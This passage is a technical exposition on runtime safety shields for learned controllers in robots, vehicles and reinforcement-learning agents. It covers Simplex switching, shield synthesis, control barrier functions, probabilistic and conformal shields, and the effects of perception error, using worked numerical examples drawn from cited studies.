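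A safety claim should therefore not count the surgeon and the navigation system as two independent layers unless the surgeon has another way of knowing where the instrument is. The remote assistant in Austin who told a Waymo car that no school bus was signalling was likewise a weak second layer, because the car's question and pictures shaped what the assistant could judge.

### Approved exit states for robots

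Industrial robots often work too fast for a person to choose the fallback, but engineers can choose it beforehand. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) observes in *Physical AI Safety* that interrupting a physical action halfway can be dangerous, and proposes that engineers define approved exit states for autonomous robots. A robot that loses permission to continue then has a planned way to end what it is doing.

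For a robot that moves a 20 kg casting from a conveyor to a lathe, the exits might look like this.

| Stage | If the power simply goes off | Approved exit |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching for the casting | Little harm, if brakes hold the arm | Stop and hold position |
| Carrying it across a walkway | The casting may fall on someone | Stop and keep gripping, then lower it onto a stand once the walkway is clear |
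| Placing it in the lathe | The casting may jam halfway | Back out along the same path |

Conventional plants already have many of these fallbacks. Engineers choose whether a valve's spring should open or close it when the power fails. Standards such as PackML, for packaging machines, and ISA-88, for batch processes, define states including holding, stopping and aborting. Gill-Lakhowal recommends checking whether the existing fallbacks cover everything an autonomous robot may do before adding new ones.

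He also separates a withdrawn permission from a fault or a hazard. If a work permit expires while the arm is carrying the casting, nobody is in danger and the arm can take ten seconds to set it down, but it doesn't have that time if a worker steps under the arm. An action may also be safe but unauthorised, such as machining a casting that belongs to another customer's order. With a single stop signal, engineers would have to choose one response for cases that need different ones.

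He also wants engineers to document how long a withdrawal takes to reach the motors, because an arm moving at 1 m/s travels half a metre during a half-second delay. Engineers should also record who approved each exit and what permission the robot had throughout the action, which would help investigators after an accident.

Gill-Lakhowal suggests testing the exits by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing the robot's behaviour with the plan. This is a good way to find stages left out of the table, but it tends to miss short ones. If the casting enters the lathe's jaws for 0.2 seconds of a ten-second cycle, a random withdrawal has a 2 per cent chance of falling in that stage, and a hundred tests would all miss it about 13 per cent of the time. Engineers should therefore also aim some tests at brief stages, especially those where the robot picks up or lets go of something.

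A learned planner makes the table harder to use. In a conventional program, the current step number determines which row applies. A network that plans each movement afresh has no numbered steps, and a second network that inferred the stage from camera images could be wrong, as Cruise's collision detector was. It is safer to select the exit from simple measurements, such as those from a weight sensor in the wrist, a switch in the gripper and the angles of the joints. These are enough to establish that the arm is holding 20 kg above the walkway, but not whether the gripper has closed on a casting alone or also on a worker's hand. If it has closed on a hand, the approved exit of keeping a firm grip would be wrong.

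## How a deterministic shield wraps a learned model

An approved fallback action, such as "stop and hold position", is useful only while the machine can still carry it out safely. If a robot arm is already moving too fast to stop before it reaches a worker, the command comes too late. The shield therefore has to intervene while a safe fallback still exists, and its designers need a model of the machine to calculate the last moment when it can do so.

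### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is the classic form of runtime assurance. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed it in the 1990s so that engineers could try out new control software on a running machine. Normally the machine is run by an untrusted controller, which may perform very well but which nobody can vouch for. A simple, trusted controller that engineers have analysed thoroughly stands by, and a switching rule determines which of the two controls the machine.

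The rule depends on the recoverable states, meaning those from which the trusted controller can bring the machine back without breaking a safety limit on the way. Suppose a motorised cart balances an upright pole. The pole leans by θ degrees and is falling further at ω degrees a second, and the trusted controller can save it as long as

θ + ω/3 ≤ 12.

A pole leaning 10 degrees but momentarily still is recoverable, while one leaning only 6 degrees but falling at 24 degrees a second is not, because 6 + 8 = 14. A trip point based on angle alone would give the wrong result in at least one of these cases.

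The switch also has to happen before the sum reaches 12. If the computer checks the pole every 20 milliseconds, and the worst possible command could add 1.4 to the sum before the next check, the trusted controller has to take over at 10.6. To stop the two controllers from alternating rapidly, engineers usually return control to the learned model only once the sum is well inside the recoverable region, say below 6.

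This rule assumes nothing about the untrusted controller except the physical limits of the motor, so an unverified neural network can serve as the untrusted controller. The tank's interlock is the simplest case of the same idea. Its trusted controller is a closing valve, and the recoverable states are the levels from which the valve can still close in time. GlucOS uses a closely related design, returning to a simple controller once its network has used up an insulin allowance.

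The design is weak when the trusted controller is poor, because that controller can recover from few states and so has to take over early and often. In an extreme example from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), the shield intervened at every step on a simulated hopping robot. The robot stayed perfectly safe and earned the full reward for staying healthy, but the learned controller never controlled it.

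The same experiments show how much such caution can reduce performance. In one cart-and-pole task, the shielded controller was safe in every run but averaged a reward of only 30.7. A method that only trains the controller to keep violations rare averaged 152.0 and was safe in 98 per cent of runs, which was all the shield's target required. However, this method does not guarantee safety in advance, and another unshielded method was safe in only 81 per cent of runs.

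### Shield synthesis

Simplex requires someone to design the trusted controller. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues describe a five-step method for computing the guard from the safety rule itself. They developed it for reinforcement learning because a program that learns by trial may try dangerous actions.

1. Engineers write the safety rule as an automaton, a finite set of states with transitions between them that keeps track of whether anything has broken the rule.
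2. They write a second automaton that describes, coarsely, how the environment can respond to each action.
3. A program combines the two into a game. One player, the environment, picks what happens next from everything the model allows. The other, the controller, picks an action.
4. The program finds the winning region W, the set of states from which the controller can avoid breaking the rule forever, whatever the environment does.
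5. In each state s, the shield permits only the actions that keep the game in W:

permitted(s) = { a : every state that can follow a lies in W }.

Alshiekh and colleagues demonstrate this on a 100-litre hot-water tank. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the inlet valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. A learned controller chooses when to open the valve and tries to save heating energy, but it has to learn how that energy depends on the water level.

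The game has 602 states. Of these, 600 combine a water level with the recent history of the valve. One represents a broken rule, and the last represents tank behavior that the model does not allow. The program counts that last state as a win for the controller, because the shield's guarantee holds only while the model is correct.

To solve the game, the program works backwards from the broken rule. With the levels in whole litres, the highest safe level is 99. If the valve has to stay open for one more second, the level can rise by 2 litres, so 98 is already too high. If it has to stay open for two more seconds, 96 is too high. Opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds, so the program forbids it at 94 or above. The shield therefore allows the valve to open only up to

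99 − 3 × 2 = 93 litres.

Once the controller closes the valve, it must keep it closed for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres can drain from the tank. The lowest safe level is 1 litre, so the controller may close the valve only when the tank holds at least 4 litres.

An engineer could have worked out both numbers by hand, like the storage tank's trip point. The program becomes useful when many rules interact, because it finds the consequences of every combination. In Waymo's school-bus fault, for example, nobody had set a priority between two sensible rules. If both rules had been included in such a game and had left the car with no permitted action in some state, the program would have exposed the conflict before the car was on the road.

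Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only if at least one environment consistent with the model could then force a violation. Computing the tank's shield took less than a second. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) report in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the time grows in proportion to the size of the game, and that the best methods handle models with billions of states. The model can be kept smaller by leaving out everything irrelevant to safety, such as the price of energy or a drone's destination.

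### Restricting the choices or replacing the action

A shield can act before or after the learned controller chooses an action. In pre-shielding, the shield gives the controller a list of permitted actions to choose from. In post-shielding, the controller can choose any action, and the shield passes it on if it is safe and replaces it if it is not.

With the tank at 95 litres and its valve closed, a pre-shield would offer only "keep closed". A post-shield would let the controller command "open" but keep the valve closed. The water level is the same in both cases, but the controller can learn different things from the result.

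Pre-shielding leaves the choice among safe actions to the controller, which has more information about performance, but it requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Post-shielding works with any controller, including one that has already been trained, and the controller needs no information about the shield.

With post-shielding, the training program has to credit results to the right action when the shield replaces the controller's choice. If the controller proposes "open" but the shield keeps the valve closed, a badly written program credits the energy saved to "open". Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action that the shield carried out. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the controller submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. In one of their experiments, a robot had to avoid walls and another moving robot.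 Only the version with three ranked actions and no penalty for unsafe proposals found the best path.

### Changing the command as little as possible

Some commands, such as how hard a car brakes, are continuous rather than yes-or-no choices like opening a valve. For these, a filter can search for the smallest change to the command that keeps the system safe. Many such filters use a control barrier function h(x), which gives the safety margin in state x. It is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge.

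Suppose the state changes over time according to dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command. A command is acceptable if

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α h(x),

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The left side is the rate at which the command changes the margin. The margin may therefore shrink, but only in proportion to how much is left, and it can never pass zero. Among the acceptable commands, the filter selects the one closest to the learned controller's command. For h to count as a control barrier function, the machine must always have at least one acceptable command available.

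Take a car travelling at 20 m/s with 40 m of clear road before a stationary obstacle. It can brake at 8 m/s², but a command takes half a second to reach the brakes. In that time the car covers 10 m, and stopping from 20 m/s takes another 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m. The margin is

40 − 10 − 25 = 5 m.

To turn this into a filter, let s be the clear distance left when the command takes effect, here 30 m, v the speed and b the strongest braking. The margin is then h = s − v²/(2b). If the car brakes at B, the margin changes at the rate −v + vB/b, so the condition becomes

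B ≥ b × (1 − αh/v).

With α set to 2 per second, the filter requires the following at 20 m/s:

| Clear road | Margin | Least braking required |
|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 10 m | None |
| 40 m | 5 m | 4 m/s² |
| 35 m | 0 m | 8 m/s² |

With 40 m to go, the filter doesn't change the learned controller's command if it brakes at 5 m/s², but raises a command of 1 m/s² to 4 m/s². A Simplex design with full braking as its trusted controller would do nothing until the margin was almost gone, and then brake as hard as possible. The barrier function gives a smoother ride and requires more braking as the danger grows, whereas ATG's software in Tempe braked more gently in the worse emergencies. A smaller α makes the filter start earlier. With α at 4, it would require no braking until the margin was down to 5 m.

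A walking robot's margin has no simple formula like a braking car's, so some researchers train a network to estimate it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes a filter that searches for the nearest action such a network rates as safe. If the filter finds none within a fixed number of steps, it uses a learned fallback. The search is the same as before, but the proof that the margin stays positive no longer applies because the network's estimate can be wrong.

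Other filters predict an action's outcome in a simulator. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested one on networks that control robot arms, using an exact simulator. The share of safe episodes rose in all eight combinations of network and benchmark, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. In one, it rose from 70.5 to 94.0 per cent, as the filter changed 50 of 200 episodes from unsafe to safe and 3 from safe to unsafe. In another, it reached only 63.4 per cent. So even a filter that predicts perfectly needs a good action to replace the bad one.

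### Shields that allow a small risk

A strict shield gives every event in its model equal weight, however improbable. If a gust of wind could push a drone into a building once in a million flights, the shield forbids the route. In strong enough winds, it may forbid every action, including hovering in place.

A probabilistic shield uses a model with probabilities and permits actions whose risk is low enough. In the version that Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, use, the risk of action a in state s over the next h steps is

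risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × r(s′),

where P is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and r(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation that any controller could achieve over the remaining steps. The shield permits the action if its risk is at most δ.

Suppose flying through a gap has a 2 per cent chance of putting the drone where a crash is certain, and otherwise leaves it where its lowest possible risk of crashing is 1 per cent. The total risk is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.01, or just under 3 per cent. A shield permits this action if its risk limit, δ, is 0.03, but blocks it if δ is 0.01. If no action meets the limit, the shield permits only the least risky ones.

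The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) instead compares each action with the safest one available. It permits an action if δ times its risk is no more than the lowest risk in that state. With δ at 0.5, the controller may take up to twice that lowest risk. A higher δ makes this shield stricter but makes Pranger and Könighofer's more lenient, so a threshold is hard to interpret without its definition.

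The stated risk can also be much lower than the risk of the whole mission. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, a controller chooses at each of four steps between a safe action and a risky one with a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and the overall limit is 10 per cent. The shield permits the risky action at every step, because the controller could still behave safely from then on. A controller that takes it every time has a 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34 per cent chance of disaster. The rate limit on the lane estimate had the same weakness.

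A shield could add up the risks already taken, but Könighofer and colleagues reject this because the total is hard to compute and would restrict the controller for dangers that have already passed. Their choice is reasonable for training in a simulator, but the safety argument for a machine near people has to include the total risk. Engineers would have to calculate it separately or set δ low enough that even the worst sequence is acceptable.

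Probabilistic shields can allow better performance than strict ones. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver a package past buildings, with a 5 per cent chance in each cell that the wind would displace it. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest and riskiest path. With a risk limit of zero, it took a long detour around a building. With limits of 3 and 5 per cent over 20 steps, it flew between the buildings but stayed slightly farther from the walls. At these two limits, it learned faster and earned more reward than it did with no shield or the strict one, although violations rose with the limit.

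The probabilities in the model are estimates, and a shield that treats them as exact can miss its safety target. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this by accounting for the uncertainty in the estimates, which makes the shield more cautious when data are scarce.

### Effects on learning speed and reward

A shield often speeds up learning, even though it forbids some of what the controller could try. Without a shield, a learner spends much of its time crashing and starting again, so it seldom gets far enough to find out what earns a reward.

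In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues measured a shield's effect in a task with obstacles. A program that chose its actions at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. Behind a shield, the same program could not crash and reached the goal after about 47 steps. A shielded learner that starts out behaving almost randomly therefore finds the reward much sooner.

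Jansen and colleagues found a similar result in the arcade game Pac-Man. They trained a simple learner for 300 games, with a shield that checked ten steps ahead for collisions with ghosts.

| Maze | Ghosts | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

The benefit shrinks with more ghosts, because looking ten steps ahead is not enough to foresee that several ghosts will surround the player. Scores still improved in every maze. A shield for the largest maze took about five and a half hours to compute, even though the researchers had cut the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to far fewer by ignoring the dots the player collects.

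Until recently, anyone who wanted to use such a shield had to write much of the connecting software themselves. Pranger and Könighofer released tempestpy, a library that attaches a shield to standard training programs in a few lines of code. They also released MiniGridSafe, a set of small grid worlds with slippery tiles and hostile opponents, which automatically generates the model for the shield.

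In one of these worlds, a learner has to cross slippery ground beside lava. Shields with limits of 1 and 0.1 per cent led to high rewards early in training and few falls into the lava. The unshielded learner eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training. In another world, an opponent tries to catch the learner. With a strict shield, the learner soon reached its goal and kept avoiding capture, while the unshielded one never learned to escape. These results are averages over only five runs. The tool also has to store every state of the model separately, so for now it suits small problems.

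A shield can also help a learner that trains only on previously recorded data. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that shielded learners needed less data to reach the same performance as unshielded ones. With plenty of data, this advantage mostly disappeared.

The gains are not universal. In Alshiekh and colleagues' tests on a submarine game, the shield prevented violations but left the score unchanged. Carr and colleagues found little benefit in a pursuit task where collisions were already rare. A shield can also do harm by blocking useful actions. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) built shields from a model learned during training. These shields reduced unsafe training episodes in all seven tests, from 8,723 to 38 in the best case. In two tests, however,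 the finished controller performed worse than those trained by either of the other methods.

A shield that doesn't plan ahead can increase violations. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, tested a strict shield on a racing game in which the car must stay off the grass. Its sensors detected nearby grass perfectly but didn't account for the car's momentum. The car left the track 18 per cent more often than with no shield. By the time the shield rejected an action as unsafe, the car was probably going too fast for any other action to keep it on the track. The winning region and the barrier function are meant to prevent this situation.

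### Whether a shielded controller learns to be safe

Suppose the hot-water tank stands at 95 litres and the learned controller keeps commanding "open". The post-shield keeps the valve closed each time, so the tank doesn't overflow and the controller receives the same reward as if it had commanded "keep closed". Training therefore doesn't teach it to prefer the safe command. If somebody later removes the shield, or the shield fails, the tank overflows.

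*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) describes simulated vehicles that learned to avoid each other and obstacles with the help of a safety filter. Without the filter, vehicles trained with one common method collided in 98.3 per cent of episodes. Those trained with a method that stays closer to the actions in its training data collided in 8.0 per cent. When the number of vehicles rose from 3 to 16, there were collisions in every episode with both methods.

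The simplest reply is to leave the shield on, as we do with a boiler's relief valve. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a controller trained behind a shield converges to the best policy (rule for choosing actions) that safety allows, provided that the shield prevents every violation and restricts the controller no more than necessary, and that the same shield stays in place after training. The shield is in effect part of the controller's environment. *FAITH* (2026) also trains controllers behind a shield, with no safety term in the reward.

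Yang and colleagues object that shielded learners can end up with a poor policy even when the shield has perfect information. Their argument concerns training in which the learner draws actions until the shield accepts one, then updates itself as if the accepted action had been its first draw. The update then uses the wrong probabilities. This does not contradict the proof, because the error is in how the update is calculated. A learner avoids the error by using the probabilities that apply after the shield has removed the unsafe actions.

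Leaving the shield on satisfies the formal safety argument. But, like the storage tank's optimiser, a controller that constantly proposes actions the shield has to override raises the demand rate, so any flaw in the shield matters more. Engineers can track the demand rate by logging how often the shield blocks or replaces an action.

 

Several methods train the controller to rely less on its shield. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest penalising the controller for proposing unsafe actions even though the shield blocks them, but they warn that the trained controller may still propose some. Yang and colleagues calculate how safe every available action is, including those the controller did not try, and train it to prefer the safer ones. With perfect sensors, their controller had 25.7 per cent fewer violations than one with a strict shield and 50.2 per cent fewer than one with no shield.

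Carr and colleagues withdrew the shield after 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes, either at once or by applying it less and less often. They counted violations during and after training and averaged the counts over six tasks.

| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out | 27 | 5 |
| Kept on | 0 | 0 |

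Phasing out the shield removed more than 99 per cent of the violations, so a controller can learn most of what its shield enforces. It has to make some real mistakes to learn this, which is acceptable in a simulator but not when it operates beside a worker.

*Distilling Safety Filters* avoids those mistakes by training the controller to imitate the filter's corrections. Afterwards, the vehicles did not collide in their training setting, even without the filter. With 16 vehicles instead of 3, they collided in 2 to 13 per cent of episodes, and the versions trained to pursue their goals more strongly collided more often.

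## What a shield must know for its guarantee to hold

A shield guarantees that the machine never breaks the safety rule, provided that the measured state is correct, the model of the system is correct and the shield acts in time. A proof can show that the guarantee follows from these conditions, but only evidence about the sensors, the machine and the computer can show that the conditions hold. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers write down such conditions for every learned component, including the sensor quality, delay and surroundings it depends on.

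The braking car from the previous section illustrates what happens when a condition fails. At 20 m/s with 40 m of clear road, it covers 10 m before its brakes respond and another 25 m while stopping, leaving a 5 m margin.

### Acting in time

Timing is the easiest condition to check. If the brakes respond after 0.75 seconds instead of 0.5, the car travels another 5 m, which uses up the safety margin.

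The delay comes from more than the brakes. Al-Eryani (2026) points out in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* that the machine has to stay recoverable over the total delay, and that a monitor working from a series of readings may be calculating an old state. If the shield combines the last five frames from a camera that takes 20 a second, its estimate may describe the car as it was four frames earlier, which is 0.2 seconds or 4 m of road. Engineers can measure such delays and subtract them from the margin. But a shield that allows for more uncertainty usually has more to compute, which adds delay, so some of its extra caution only offsets that delay.

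### A distance that is 8 m too long

Suppose a learned detector reports 40 m of clear road when only 32 m is clear. The shield calculates a margin of 5 m, but the true margin is 32 − 10 − 25 = −3 m. Even if the car commanded full braking at once, it would hit the obstacle at about 7 m/s.

At 40 m, the braking filter requires only 4 m/s², which is less than full braking. If the detector keeps overstating the distance by 8 m, and the learned controller brakes no harder than the filter requires, the car hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s while the filter still calculates 8 m of road ahead. This happens even though the shield's software has no bug and its proof is still valid.

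A shield can allow for detector error by subtracting the detector's largest error from the reported distance, but this requires the error to have a limit, and a neural network's error has none. If a detector never overstates the distance by more than 8 m, the shield can apply full braking by the time the reported distance falls to 43 m. The car then brakes 8 m too early whenever the detector is right.

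According to *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026), most safety filters assume perfect information about the state. Some newer filters allow for errors. Those that work from a single estimate tend to permit collisions as the error grows, while those that consider a set of possible states become too cautious when it is unclear which way to steer around an obstacle.

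### Conformal shielding

To get a set of possible states out of a network that normally gives one answer, developers can use conformal prediction. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. They collect calibration images that they did not use in training and for which they know the true state.
2. For each image, they record the probability that the network assigned to the true state.
3. They choose a cut-off that this probability reached in slightly more than 95 per cent of the images.
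4. In service, the network returns every state whose probability reaches the cut-off.

If new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, the set contains the true state at least 95 per cent of the time. This requires no assumption about the shape of the network's errors.

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, build a shield on such sets. It permits an action only if an ordinary shield would permit it in every state in the set:

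permitted(set) = the actions that are in permitted(s) for every s in the set.

Scarbro and colleagues tried this on a simulated aircraft that has to follow the centreline of a taxiway, with a small wheeled robot standing in for the aircraft. The network sorts each camera image into one of 15 states, which combine five distances from the line with three headings. The controller can go straight, left or right. If the set contains "far left" and "slightly left", turning right suits both. If it contains the left edge and the right edge, there may be no action that suits both, and the shield then permits nothing. They call this being stuck.

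The proven guarantee covers only a single image from the calibration distribution, for which the set contains the true state with the stated probability. Scarbro and colleagues hope to show that each permitted action is low-risk with the same probability, but they leave that for future work because a shielded aircraft does not visit the same states as the one that supplied the calibration images. Suppose the network's sets are right for 99 per cent of images near the line and 85 per cent of images near the edge. If an aircraft spends more time near the edge than the calibration aircraft did, its sets will be right less often than the stated 95 per cent. Even the result they hope for assumes perfect perception from the next step onwards.

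For the whole run there is no guarantee, only a calculation. Scarbro and colleagues counted the network's errors on test images, built a model from the counts, and had a program work out how often the aircraft in that model leaves the taxiway. They do prove a bound for a shield with perfect perception. If no permitted action carries a risk above λ, the risk over n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ,

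provided that the aircraft starts safe and never gets stuck. With λ at 10 per cent, the strictest limit they tried, the bound over 30 steps is 96 per cent, which is hardly worth having.

Ninety-five per cent coverage per image also gives a weaker guarantee over a whole run. If the misses were independent, all 30 sets would contain the true state in 21 per cent of runs (0.95³⁰). In practice misses cluster, so more runs would be free of them, but the remaining runs would have several in a row.

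One way around this is to calibrate on runs instead of images. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a bound that covers every sampled moment of a run at once. Suppose developers record 100 runs, note the largest error in each, and find that the 96th smallest is 8 m. There is then at least a 95 per cent probability that the error in a new run of the same kind will stay within 8 m throughout. This is much closer to what the braking car needs. The probability is still an average over similar runs, so it may be wrong for foggy ones. Developers also need to know the true state throughout every calibration run. A claim of 99.9 per cent takes at least 999 runs, because with fewer the method gives no finite bound.

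In the taxiing test, the aircraft generally left the taxiway less often with a shield that used 95 per cent sets than with an ordinary shield, which relied on the network's single best answer, and it completed more runs. At 99 and 99.5 per cent there were fewer failures, but the aircraft got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs than with the ordinary shield. An aircraft stuck on a taxiway can stop and call for help, but a car on a motorway would be left with no permitted action while travelling at 30 m/s.

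### Error rates that do not depend on the route

A controller changes which states the aircraft visits. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) therefore estimate the network's error rates separately for each true state, for example how often it answers "centre" when the aircraft is at the left edge. That rate doesn't depend on how often the aircraft goes there. Because the data are finite, they estimate each rate as an interval, and the shield uses the intervals to update the probability of every state after each action and each image.

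They give a small worked example with two positions. Before the image arrives, the probability that the aircraft is in position 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then gives an answer that it gives 70 to 90 per cent of the time in position 1 and 20 to 40 per cent of the time in position 2. The lowest probability of position 1 that fits these numbers is

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54,

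and the highest is 0.87. The shield goes by the lowest. An action that is safe only in position 1 passes if the shield requires a probability of 50 per cent and fails if it requires 60.

The resulting guarantee has two parts. First, the intervals computed from the data contain the true error rates, with a confidence that the designer chooses. Second, if they do, every permitted action meets its stated probability of safety. The second part follows mathematically, but the first can fail when conditions change. In fog, the network might give the same answer 60 per cent of the time in position 2, well outside the interval of 20 to 40 per cent. The method also needs so much computation that the version with the guarantee works for small models but not the largest ones. A faster version based on sampling has no guarantee.

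Engineers can estimate how well a safety guarantee carries over to a new environment if they have data from it. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) first build a model from one environment, with intervals for its rates, and calculate how safe the system is for any rates within those intervals. They then collect data in the second environment and calculate the probability that its rates fall inside the same intervals. For example, an airport might find a 90 per cent probability that the intervals contain the rates for its taxiways, and that if they do, at least 95 per cent of runs are safe. Widening the intervals raises the first figure but lowers the second. Neither figure applies to weather that is missing from the data.

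### Correcting a reading at runtime

A different approach leaves the controller unchanged and changes the reading it receives. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) does this for a simulated car that must stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. One network finds the car ahead in the camera image and another finds the lane.

To learn how these networks go wrong, the researchers drove the simulated car for three hours in 20 kinds of weather and collected about 5,000 pairs of true states and readings. They used these pairs to train a third network to infer which states might have produced a given reading. Its weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers, so repeated queries give different answers, which together form the set. At each moment the correction picks the riskiest state in the set, the one closest to a collision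 or to leaving the lane, and the controller acts as if that state were the true one. If the detector reports 40 m and the set runs from 32 to 43 m, the car brakes as if the distance were 32 m.

Miao and colleagues tested every combination of three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers, for a total of 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all of them with the simulator's true positions, but in only nine with the networks' readings, all in clear weather. The correction made 33 of the other 45 scenarios safe (73 per cent), and trips in those 33 took on average 2.8 per cent longer than with perfect readings.

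In the other 12 scenarios, the true state was outside the set at some point. Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car stays safe if the set always contains the true state, so these failures do not contradict the proof. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time.

That 91.2 per cent is a surprisingly poor guide to safety. All three controllers faced the same bad weather on the same roads with the same correction, yet one was safe in all 15 of its bad-weather scenarios, another in 12 and the third in 6. A controller that leaves more room can presumably stay safe through a few moments with the wrong set.

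The proof also assumes that any action that is safe in the riskiest state is safe in the less risky ones. This is natural for distance, since braking hard enough for a car 32 m ahead is also enough for one 40 m ahead, but it is doubtful for lane position. If the set includes positions near both edges of the lane, steering right keeps a car near the left edge in its lane but sends a car near the right edge out of it. A conformal shield might permit no action in that situation, whereas this correction would pick a side.

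All of these methods assume that nobody falsifies the measurements. Al-Eryani proves that where somebody might, the guarantee requires enough trustworthy sensors to establish whether the machine is near its safety limit.

### When the model of the system comes from data

Even with a perfect measurement, a probabilistic shield depends on probabilities that engineers usually have to estimate from trials. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces each estimate with an interval, and the shield assumes the worst values that the intervals allow.

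How wide the intervals are depends on the number of trials. Suppose an action has never yet caused a crash. At 95 per cent confidence, the interval method in that paper gives these upper limits for the true probability of a crash:

| Trials without a crash | If the shield needs one such limit | If it needs 1,000 at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 65% |
| 100 | 3.6% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 1.1% |
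| 20,000 | 0.02% | 0.05% |

The last column is higher because all 1,000 intervals have to be right together, so each has to be wider.

The experiments used small simulated tasks, including a version of Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per action in each state. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the safety target. With more data, the robust shields became less cautious, and the learners' rewards approached those of a learner whose shield had the exact probabilities. Shields that treated the estimates as exact often allowed high rewards from the start, but they frequently missed the safety target with small and moderate samples. The robust shields met it, but each test used only 15 episodes (runs from start to finish) and three repetitions, so the main reason to trust them is the proof.

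Unlike the probabilistic shields in the previous section, this shield also limits the total risk of a run. Under an overall limit of 10 per cent, it starts the run with an allowance of 10 per cent and tracks what remains. A controller that takes a 10 per cent risk at the first step has used the whole allowance and must act safely from then on. If the data put the risk between 8 and 12 per cent, the shield treats it as 12 per cent, and the controller cannot simply take it even once.

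But no number of trials can show that something is impossible. A drone might still meet a bird after 20,000 uneventful flights. The researchers therefore have to assume either that they know which outcomes can occur, or that no possible outcome has a probability below some known minimum. Like the complete list of cases for the tank, this assumption comes from the engineer, not from the data.

### Shields that learn along with the controller

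A simulator can easily provide twenty thousand samples of every action, but on a real machine some of those samples would be crashes. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts with no data and lets the shield and the controller improve together. The method assumes that the possible outcomes of each action are known but their probabilities are not. After every 1,000 training episodes, a program re-estimates the probabilities from the outcomes observed so far and computes a new shield.

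This shield offers little protection early on. With no data, the intervals are so wide that nearly every action looks unsafe, and a strict shield would permit nothing. In that case, Brorholt and colleagues' shield permits every action whose estimated safety is within one percentage point of the best available. It mostly runs on this rule until the first update, and a ranking based on no data can't be worth much. The learner also takes a random action in 5 per cent of steps, whether or not the shield permits it. Brorholt and colleagues added this because the shield cannot distinguish an action that the data show to be dangerous from one that nobody has tried, and without the random actions the learner might never collect the data to tell them apart. This makes sense where an occasional violation during training is tolerable, but it would be a poor choice beside a worker.

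How far ahead the shield looks matters a great deal as well. In one task, a craft earns rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well that may pull it in. These are the results after training:

| Steps the shield looks ahead | Unsafe episodes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 50 | 13.2% | 19.36 |
| 100 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

Without a shield, the craft earned a reward of 30.35, and 99.2 per cent of its episodes were unsafe. With a shield that had the true probabilities, it earned 19.86, and 4.5 per cent of episodes were unsafe. With a shield that had to estimate the probabilities, it was about as safe but earned less than half as much.

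In another task, the learner chooses between two 100-step roads, one safe and the other more rewarding but dangerous. Shields with a lookahead of 75 steps or less let it take the dangerous road, and 40.1 per cent of episodes ended badly. With a lookahead of 100 steps, it took the safe road.

Adaptive shields do not always help. In a task where an aircraft has to avoid another that changes altitude at random, 8.3 per cent of episodes were unsafe with the adaptive shield and 7.3 per cent with no shield. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the learner finds a mediocre route early and flies it often. That route then has plenty of data and narrow intervals, so it looks safer than untried routes, and the shield keeps the aircraft on it.

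### What caution costs

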